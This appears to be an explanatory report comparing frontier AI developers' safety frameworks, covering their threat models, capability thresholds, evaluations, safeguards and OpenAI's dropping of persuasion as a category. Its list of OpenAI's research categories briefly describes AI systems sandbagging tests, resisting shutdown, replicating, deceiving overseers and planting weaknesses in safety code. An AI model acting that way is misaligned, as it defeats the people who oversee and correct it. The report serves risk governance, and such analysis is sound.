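# Where frontier AI developers' safety frameworks still differ, and whether their threat models are independent

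## What a safety framework contains and how the developers came to have one

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of frontier models, the most capable of the day, states which severe dangers it watches for, what level of danger will make it act, and what it will then do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, came up with the idea. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December. METR counted twelve companies with frameworks by the end of 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its a Frontier Safety Framework. The frameworks began as voluntary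 promises, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one, and the EU's Code of Practice asks its signatories for something similar.

Most AI risks fall outside these frameworks. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, sets out which risks they suit. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum, a framework suits a risk when the model adds something that existing tools such as search engines do not, the harm could be severe and wide (many people, or tens of billions of dollars), there is a credible route to it, and it could be sudden or irreversible. The Forum includes some credible but improbable scenarios because the damage would be so great.

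### From threat model to decision

The frameworks follow the same steps of reasoning, though a few leave one out. They go from a threat model to a threshold, then to an evaluation, a safeguard and a decision. For example, eleven of METR's twelve documents cover, in some form, the danger that a model might help a novice make a biological weapon.

The work starts with a threat model, which describes how an AI model could lead to severe harm, including who acts, what steps they take, and what results. In this case, someone with an undergraduate science degree wants to cause mass casualties and has to obtain or make a dangerous agent and then use it. The analyst asks where that person would get stuck today and whether a model's advice would get them past that point.

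According to the Frontier Model Forum, analysts may start with a catastrophe and look for the places where a model would help, or start with what models can do and look for ways to misuse it. They survey experts, hold workshops with specialists in biosecurity or cybersecurity, and run tabletop exercises. Nuclear engineers can estimate risk from how often components have failed, but frontier AI lacks a record of past accidents, so estimates rest mostly on expert judgement. If the experts leave out a danger at this stage, it gets no threshold, and a company has no reason to test for it.

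A threshold marks the point at which the model's help becomes serious enough to require a response. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It identifies them by tracing the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and working out the minimum capabilities a model would need for each. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold for the novice at AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential, and to deploy them. This threshold depends heavily on how much help counts as significant. Specialists call such help uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to cause harm. Uplift can only be measured against a chosen baseline, such as what a person could find with a search engine, and a model that only repeats that information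 provides none.

Evaluations then test whether the model has reached the threshold. METR reports that Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running trials to see how much access to the model helped novices, measuring how well the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and scoring it on LAB-Bench, an open biology benchmark. Testers also have to draw out everything a model can do, because a test that misses some capabilities makes the model look safer than it is.

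The result is often not a clear yes or no. OpenAI judged that its deep research tool, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was still well short of the threshold. Requiring that case is safer, but making it is no easier. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that the assessments involved were more subjective than it would like.

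If the evaluators conclude that the model would help the novice, the company needs safeguards. Anthropic's are its ASL-3 protections, named after its AI Safety Levels, a graded set of standards modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. They include classifiers, which are separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers, with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic also searches for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and pays outsiders who find them. It also guards the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the classifiers. In 2024 Anthropic planned for these defences to overlap, so that slower, more thorough monitoring might catch a request that the instant filter had missed.

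Somebody then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Forum treats this decision as separate from the capability threshold. Crossing the threshold brings closer scrutiny and new safeguards, while a further criterion determines whether the company may release the model, or continue training it, with those safeguards in place. Anthropic's criterion for the novice case is a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, judge whether the risk assessment is good enough. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway, the board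 and the trust must also approve it. Outside reviewers may criticise the reasoning, and in some circumstances Anthropic must invite them to, but they have no vote.

In 2026, OpenAI went through the whole process, from evaluation to safeguards, for the risk of cyberattacks. Its evaluations suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level in its framework. On 7 August it paused internal work on the model until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. By 1 September, the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework therefore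 required stronger safeguards.

### How the frameworks spread

METR proposed the concept in 2023, and Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September of that year. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises that policy as a ladder of capability levels, each with safeguards that Anthropic had to have ready. If Anthropic could not put them in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December. Google DeepMind became the third frontier developer with a framework on 17 May 2024. Its first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI governance documents.

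In the same month, the practice spread beyond three companies. At the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which each would publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. Four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty published the kind of framework intended. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had published no such framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

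The documents are similar partly by design. Anthropic wrote in October 2024, after its first year with a policy, that it had meant to offer an example others could draw on. The overview of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the company's approach as informed by a "broader conversation" about such frameworks. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework that includes procedures for evaluation and incident response. The Forum describes channels through which developers disclose risks to one another, and it reports an emerging consensus on which dangers belong in a framework.

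### Twelve documents compared

In December 2025 METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements. All twelve included some provision for safer deployment, accountability and updates. Eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine had capability thresholds; Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none. Nine set conditions for halting deployment. Eight set conditions for halting development, and Amazon and xAI were among the four that did not. The rarest element, found in seven frameworks, was a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. Taken together, METR's lists show that only six companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42.

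These counts record only whether a framework covers a topic. METR's heading of accountability includes intentions to set up oversight, inside or outside the company, so a score of twelve out of twelve shows that every company has written something on the subject, but not that anyone can hold a company to its word. *Common Elements* also covers documents with different purposes, since Cohere and NVIDIA put more weight on risks in particular fields of use than on catastrophe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the quality of twelve developers' frameworks and was more critical. The median framework scored about 18 per cent, and a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 per cent. The paper criticised commitments so vague that an outsider could neither predict what a company would do nor check afterwards whether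 it had done what it promised.

METR's count is also partly out of date. It used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, and two of those three have since been replaced. Anthropic's changed more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company rewrote the whole policy, and its promises to delay development now depend largely on where its competitors stand, though it remains free to pause for other reasons. It is unclear whether METR would still count Anthropic among the eight developers with conditions for halting development.

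The table gives the editions for the seven developers that matter most here.

| Developer | Document | Edition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4 | Effective 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2; rewrite announced August 2026 | 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | The edition METR compared | On METR's list in December 2025 |
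| xAI | Risk Management Framework | The edition METR compared | On METR's list in December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | The edition METR compared | On METR's list in December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | The edition METR compared | On METR's list in December 2025 |

Some rows are more certain to be current than others. METR's index lists version 3.4 as Anthropic's newest policy, the ninth edition in under three years, and the latest edition on Google DeepMind's own list is 3.1. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon may each have issued a newer version since December 2025, so their rows describe their frameworks as of that month.

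OpenAI's position is the least settled. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, and much of the text dates from 2023. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out there, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. On 18 November OpenAI published safeguards in three stages, for research, internal use and outside release. They include training without internet access and a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It is unclear whether these safeguards replace any part of version 2. OpenAI (2026) also has a Frontier Governance Framework, which shares its name with Microsoft's document and explains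 how OpenAI's practices meet new legal requirements. The company still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation.

The remaining differences between these documents can be useful. A company cannot test for a danger that has not occurred to its staff, but a rival with a different list may already be testing for it. In the editions that METR compared, Google DeepMind covered harmful manipulation, while Anthropic and OpenAI did not. If manipulation turned out to be a severe danger, at least one large developer would have been looking for it. Developers can also borrow safeguards from each other. Under its policy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard against one of Anthropic's priority risks if there is strong evidence that the safeguard is much better than its own and would cost no more to adopt.

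None of this helps with a danger that nobody has listed. METR found three threat models most often across the twelve documents: biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The Forum's consensus covers much the same threats. That agreement is reassuring if separate teams reached it independently from the evidence. If they mostly took it from one another, a danger missing from one framework is probably missing from the others too, so no rival would notice the omission.

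## Which dangers each developer lists: OpenAI's revised categories and the alternatives

OpenAI has published the rule it uses to choose the dangers in its framework, so its list is the easiest to examine. The 2023 edition tracked four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In April 2025 the company cut the list to three. It dropped persuasion, moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a secondary list, and split autonomy into several entries. OpenAI described the result as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

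### The five tests

OpenAI calls a danger area with formal thresholds a Tracked Category. An area qualifies only if its risk passes all five of these tests:

- Plausible: it is possible to trace a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
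- Net new: people could not already bring about the outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021. An outcome also counts as new if frontier AI puts it within reach of a new kind of actor, on a larger scale or at a lower cost.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to prevent it once the outcome had occurred.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's framework partly informed these tests.

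Biological weapons meet all five criteria. The causal path is that a model could guide a novice through laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. OpenAI can test for this with evaluations that cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and check, for example, whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures or order materials online. On severity, OpenAI warns that a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could kill millions. The risk is new because the novice could not have done the work with the tools of 2021, and it is hard to remedy because society has few defences once a contagious agent is spreading. Measurability is the criterion they meet least well, because good answers to questions about a weapon don't prove that a person with those answers could make one. OpenAI therefore allows for deeper studies, including laboratory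 trials, when the automated tests leave doubt.

OpenAI's explanation for dropping persuasion is much shorter. It writes that its framework is for risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria". It doesn't go through the tests one at a time, but the reference to severe harm suggests that persuasion fails on severity. If a campaign used a model to swing a national election, the damage could be enormous, but it would not consist of thousands of deaths, and nobody could put a reliable dollar figure on it. The new government might later start a war or wreck the economy, but the model's contribution would be hard to isolate from the decisions many other people had made since the election.

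Persuasion comes closer to meeting some of OpenAI's other criteria. A persuasive model could plausibly help a propaganda campaign. The risk may also be net new, because although states and parties have always run propaganda, OpenAI's definition takes account of scale and cost. It is harder to measure, because a test can show that a model changes opinions without showing that the change would lead to disaster. Some of the harm can be remedied, since people can change their minds back, but a country cannot easily rerun an election. These arguments would not save the category under OpenAI's rule, because failing on severity alone rules it out.

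### What OpenAI tracks and what it only studies

The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself. Each has a High threshold and a Critical threshold above it. OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and to securing such a model during development. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

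OpenAI also has five Research Categories, for areas that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet pass the tests:

- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.
- Sandbagging means performing differently on a test than in real use, for example by hiding a dangerous skill.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to survive, make copies, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep running.
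- Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers and planting weaknesses in safety code.
- Nuclear and radiological capabilities are those that would help someone develop or obtain such weapons.

OpenAI promises to develop threat models for its Research Categories, look for better ways to measure the capabilities, and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. These categories have no thresholds of their own, so there is no fixed point at which a finding must stop a release. A finding can still change how OpenAI judges a model in a Tracked Category. If a model sandbags, testers have to overcome the behaviour or assume a cautious upper limit for its true ability. If a model with High capabilities tends to undermine safeguards, OpenAI has to show that the safeguards would hold anyway.

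OpenAI puts nuclear weapons on its secondary list, despite their undisputed severity, for two reasons. Building a working weapon takes fissile material, specialised equipment and classified expertise, all of which are hard to get. Much of the knowledge is also classified, so nobody can study the danger fully outside a classified setting. The second reason relates to the measurability test and shows a drawback of the whole rule. A danger can lose its threshold because a company cannot test for it, even if the danger has not changed. OpenAI partly compensates by training its models to refuse help with such weapons and by consulting US national security officials.

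OpenAI treated self-improvement more generously than persuasion. It separated self-improvement from the old autonomy category because it judged the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. The company warns that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could do severe harm in ways that are hard to predict. New risks might appear faster than its present oversight could identify and reduce them, including the risk that people lose control of the AI system itself. These worries are reasonable, but as with persuasion, faster research could lead to thousands of deaths only through many later events and decisions. OpenAI needs to explain why such an indirect path is good enough for self-improvement but not for persuasion.

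OpenAI was still using the 2025 list when it assessed Astra in September 2026, though its planned rewrite may change it.

### How the other lists compare

The table compares OpenAI's list with eight others. For Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and Cohere, it uses the editions in METR's December 2025 comparison. Meta's row shows the two areas in its original framework. "Not listed" means that the danger has no category of its own, though the company may still test for it elsewhere.

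| Developer | Weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research and loss of control | Manipulation and other harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological under research | Tracked | Self-improvement tracked; autonomy, replication, sandbagging and undermining safeguards under research | Not listed |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | CBRN | Listed | AI research and misalignment | Harmful manipulation |
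| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological | Not listed; deferred in version 2.2 | Automated research and misaligned systems | Not listed |
| Meta | Chemical and biological | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| xAI | Listed under malicious use | Listed under malicious use | Loss of control | Not listed |
| Microsoft | CBRN | Listed | Advanced autonomy, including AI research | Not listed |
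| Amazon | CBRN | Listed | Automated AI research | Not listed |
| NVIDIA | CBRN | Listed | Not listed | Persuasion and manipulation; discrimination on a large scale |
| Cohere | Not listed | Malware and insecure code | Not listed | Child sexual exploitation; unlawful discrimination |

The developers agree most about weapons and cyberattacks, although Anthropic has no cyber threshold and Cohere has no weapons category. They differ more about what a model might do without a malicious user. Meta's original list omits this, while Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic all treat it as a separate danger.

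NVIDIA and Cohere have the widest lists in the sense that they include harms most of the others leave to ordinary product rules. Discrimination by a company's hiring software would probably not pass OpenAI's severity test, and it is not a new harm, since employers discriminated long before 2021. But Cohere sells its models to businesses, whose customers and staff are much more likely to meet this kind of harm than a biological attack. Neither company has capability thresholds, however, so these lists demand less of them than their width suggests. Google DeepMind's entry for manipulation is more demanding because it has a Critical Capability Level, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and so cause severe harm.

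### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

Anthropic's omission of cyberattacks is the most surprising gap in the table. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation, but Anthropic put off deciding on a threshold and matching safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite had no cyber category, and neither did version 3.4 five months later. Anthropic now has four thresholds: helping people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, helping expert teams develop new ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields. Nuclear and radiological weapons have no threshold of their own either, although Anthropic's March 2025 changelog mentions one for CBRN development.

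Anthropic does not explain in its policy why it leaves out cyberattacks. It says only, in general terms, that it wants to keep the document focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. In a footnote, it explains that "catastrophic" refers to the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic may think that cyberattacks usually fall short of this. It also argues that automated AI research could make other threats develop very quickly, so it may expect its research threshold to give warning of dangerous cyber capabilities. Both are guesses, and neither is easy to reconcile with OpenAI's decision to treat cybersecurity as one of its three main dangers.

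A lack of capability is not a convincing explanation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported that organisations in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for defensive security work, used its Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026. Attackers could presumably use such models to find vulnerabilities too.

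Anthropic still tests for cyber capabilities and restricts access to them. Approved security professionals can apply for one of three tiers of access. The lowest covers defensive work such as analysing malware, the middle one adds authorised simulated attacks, and the highest is for a small group of organisations that may test systems such as power grids. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, ten challenges that each require a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model made five attempts at each challenge under each set of restrictions. For an ordinary user, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With defensive access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With access for simulated attacks, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as Help Net Security reported.

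The numbers are small, but they suggest that the safeguards, more than any lack of skill, kept the ordinary user from succeeding. Anthropic decides who may use these capabilities and can widen access when it likes. Its policy sets no threshold of cyber capability that would call for stronger protection, so outsiders have no fixed standard for judging its decisions.

### Persuasion: usage rules or a tracked danger?

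When OpenAI removed the persuasion category, it left the subject to other rules. The company restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates influence operations that use them. Its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, prohibits using them to manipulate political views. OpenAI also argues that many of the problems need a response from society as a whole, and it supports laws and technical standards that help people tell where content came from. However, Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported for Fortune that the company would no longer assess new models for their power to persuade or manipulate before releasing them.

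There is a decent case for using usage rules to deal with disinformation. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, thought this approach was reasonable. He said that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Researchers at Cornell and MIT have found that conversations with chatbots can lead people to question conspiracy theories, and a model that is good at this may be just as good at spreading them. Whether persuasion is harmful depends largely on who is using it and for what, and a company can learn more about this from how people use the product than from testing the model before release.

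But OpenAI could have had both usage rules and a Tracked Category for persuasion, as it does for biological weapons. The Model Spec is also partly aspirational. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI reorganised it in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency, but conceded that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version.

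Critics objected to the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that downgrading the danger was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies dropping risks from their guidelines just as their systems were getting closer to posing them. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, said that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion could be extremely dangerous to children or to people living under authoritarian governments. Her objection is really to how high OpenAI sets its threshold, because harm to individual children can be terrible without meeting a definition that starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

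In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised a more difficult objection for OpenAI, that persuasion was not even a Research Category. He accepted that many aspects of the problem needed a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI from doing its part. He also noted that OpenAI's 2023 edition set the Critical level for persuasion at a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model could presumably persuade employees to drop their safeguards, and it is hard to see why a company would not want warning of it. Even if persuasion fails the five tests, that cannot explain the omission, because Research Categories are for dangers that fail them.

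When OpenAI made its decision, nobody had shown that AI could out-argue skilled people who were trying hard to win. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The team came mainly from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, then rated it again. They did not know which kind of persuader they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in people's ratings with the change after a chat about something unrelated to politics.

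The AI was more persuasive than every group. It moved opinions 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.6 points further than the top performers in a persuasion tournament, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. To give the debaters a good chance, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 of them, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them for research time and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned for about eight hours of coaching, during which they could study what the AI would have said in their place. The coaching reduced the AI's lead but did not eliminate it.

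The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

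In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after the conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had long raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of this wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the same positions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

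The results weaken the argument that persuasion is too hard to measure. Recruiting debaters and canvassers takes months, but a developer checking a new model could leave them out and compare the model with an unrelated chat. The results also help the case that the danger is net new, since a model can hold far more conversations than any team of canvassers. However, OpenAI requires a measurement that closely tracks severe harm. A change of opinion about British policy among paid volunteers does not come close to meeting that requirement, and a £1 donation is not much closer. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that it would be difficult to get people outside a paid survey to spend 14 minutes in such a text conversation.

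The fading of the effects supports OpenAI's position on remedies, but less than it first appears. An effect only has to last until election day to change a vote, and a follow-up after several months cannot show how much of it remained after a week. People also talk to chatbots repeatedly, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations stop the effect from fading.

On this evidence, OpenAI can defend not giving persuasion a formal threshold. Leaving persuasion off the research list is much harder to defend, because the open questions are about threat models and measurement, which is the work OpenAI promises for a Research Category. OpenAI does still list harmful manipulation as a risk category in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the separate document it wrote to meet legal requirements.

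## How a threshold is defined: Meta's outcomes and the others' capabilities

Developers that list the same danger can still disagree about when a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI defines its biological threshold by what a model can help a person do, Anthropic by who that person is, and Google DeepMind by how much harm would follow. Meta started with the catastrophic outcome and worked backwards to a threshold.

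Most developers use capability thresholds, at least for biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains why. Capabilities measure risk less directly than a risk estimate does, but they are easier to test, and they track danger better than the computing power used in training. The Forum also sees a use for thresholds based on outcomes. For these, testers write a scenario in advance and grade the model by how much it would help a malicious actor carry it out.

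### Meta's original method

The first edition of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, started from catastrophic outcomes (Meta, 2025). It listed six, three in cybersecurity and three in chemistry and biology. One was the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. To be listed, an outcome had to pass four tests, which closely resemble the five that OpenAI later adopted. The main difference is that Meta had no separate test for measurability. Its plausibility test covered part of that requirement, because Meta had to be able to write at least one scenario for the outcome that testers could simulate.

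Meta then writes the threat scenarios. In one, a small group with limited skills becomes able to carry out complex laboratory protocols reliably. A scenario needs to cover only an essential part of the attack, because Meta reasoned that a model that can't get the attackers through an essential step can't bring about the catastrophe, however useful it is elsewhere. Meta also lists the capabilities a model would need for each scenario. For the laboratory scenario, these include reproducing complete laboratory protocols and interpreting scientific images and data.

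The first round of testing looks for the absence of danger. If the model performs poorly on the listed capabilities, training continues. If it performs well, Meta investigates whether the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, and the answer decides its level:

- Critical: the model would uniquely enable at least one scenario, and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned form of release.
- High: the model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable anyone to carry it out.
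- Moderate: the model gives no significant uplift.

Meta did not put a number on "significant". It wrote that the science of evaluation was not yet good enough for one, so experts judged the uplift and senior managers approved the result.

Meta had several reasons for defining thresholds by outcomes. Capabilities change as the technology develops, but the disasters people want to prevent stay much the same, so thresholds tied to disasters should last longer. A capability is also not harmful in itself. The ability to find software flaws is as useful for repairing them as for exploiting them, so a threshold based on capability alone could hold back models that pose no catastrophic risk. Finally, Meta wanted to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes rather than many theoretical ones.

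These are good reasons, but they don't justify the word "uniquely". Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as an "essential controlling factor" and classed a model as critical only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, hardly any model could meet this definition once a rival offered something similar. Suppose two companies each release a model that can take a novice through the laboratory work. The novice could use either one, so neither model is uniquely enabling and neither company would have to stop, even though both created the danger.

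The high level gave some protection against this, because Meta would not release a model at that level until it had reduced the risk. But the level covered only models that did not enable a scenario, so a model that enabled one, but not uniquely, strictly fit no level. Presumably Meta would have called it high. Even so, Meta defined an uplift study as one that gave the control group textbooks, the internet and existing AI models, so a rival's model would also have reduced the measured uplift.

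The outcomes also set a high bar. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the cyber outcomes in particular for this. Meta's first cyber outcome was the fully automated compromise of a company-sized network protected by best practice, such as installing every software update and requiring more than a password to log in. Many organisations lack that protection. A model that could break into an ordinary hospital's network, but not into one with the best defences, would not have met this outcome.

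Another weakness was that Meta could respond to a model that crossed its critical threshold by moving the threshold, at the moment when it had the strongest commercial reason to do so. After a model reached critical, Meta would pause and look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found one, it would write a new scenario around that barrier, update the framework and assess the model again, and the model could then move down to high. This procedure follows from the idea that every essential step is a barrier.

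### What Meta kept in 2026

In April 2026 Meta replaced this edition with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which keeps the outcomes, the scenarios and the four tests, and adds loss of control as a third area. The main change is that Meta now looks at whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario, meaning that it is a material factor. This is a much lower standard, and it deals with the problem of the two rivals because two models can both be material factors.

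Meta now rates a model high if releasing it could substantially contribute to a scenario. It rates a model critical if even continuing to develop it could do so, for example because someone might steal the weights or because the model might act on its own inside the company. The phrase "uniquely enable" now appears only in a second criterion for critical, which applies when a model's release could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned form of release. The definition no longer includes the sentence about a scenario that would not occur without this particular model. Meta also made the consequences of reaching either level milder, so the lower threshold does not by itself make the framework stricter.

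Meta also rewrote several of the scenarios. In the first cyberattack scenario, the target no longer has to have the best available defences, only security typical of organisations of its kind, which addresses the complaint about the hospital. The scenario must now result in large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Meta had expected outcomes to last longer than capabilities. The broad subjects of its outcomes have lasted, but much of the detail changed within fourteen months.

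For loss of control, the "outcomes" Meta lists are failures of control, such as losing the ability to monitor a model in use, rather than the catastrophes that could follow. Meta departs from its usual method here because it found many of those catastrophes impossible to foresee.

The new edition also shows how Meta turns an outcome into a test. For network break-ins and unknown software flaws, testers begin with simple hacking puzzles, each with one target and few defences. A model that solves fewer than 75 per cent of them in every category, with ten attempts at each, is rated moderate or lower. A model that does better is provisionally rated high, and Meta will not deploy it until testers have tried it on harder tasks. The high rating would be confirmed if, for example, the model completed an attack on a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off any of the standard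 alarms, or produced working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

These tests measure capabilities rather than casualties or financial loss. Meta infers from its threat model that a capability could lead to the outcome, so in practice its outcome-led method also relies on capability tests. Meta uses the outcomes to decide which capabilities to test and how hard the tests should be.

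### How the others word their thresholds

Google DeepMind also starts from harm when it defines its Critical Capability Levels, but unlike OpenAI, it includes the harm in the threshold. The September 2025 edition of its framework sets the cyber level at uplift that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". An evaluator therefore has to judge what a model can do and estimate how much damage people would do with it. OpenAI's evaluators only have to judge what the model can do, because OpenAI estimated the damage when it wrote the threshold.

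Anthropic's biological thresholds differ mainly in who receives the model's help. CB-1 concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, and CB-2 concerns stronger groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. CB-2 also requires larger potential damages, "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". The older edition that METR compared set the upper threshold at help for moderately resourced state programmes, whereas CB-2 also covers smaller groups if the potential damage is extreme.

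The table summarises the four developers' wording. It uses version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's.

| Developer | Lower biological threshold | Upper biological threshold | Cyber threshold | Baseline in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Critical: an expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could do all the engineering or synthesis without human intervention | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: develops exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new attack strategies from a general goal | Tools of 2021 for the lower biological threshold; none for cyber |
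| Google DeepMind | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale | None | Uplift with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |
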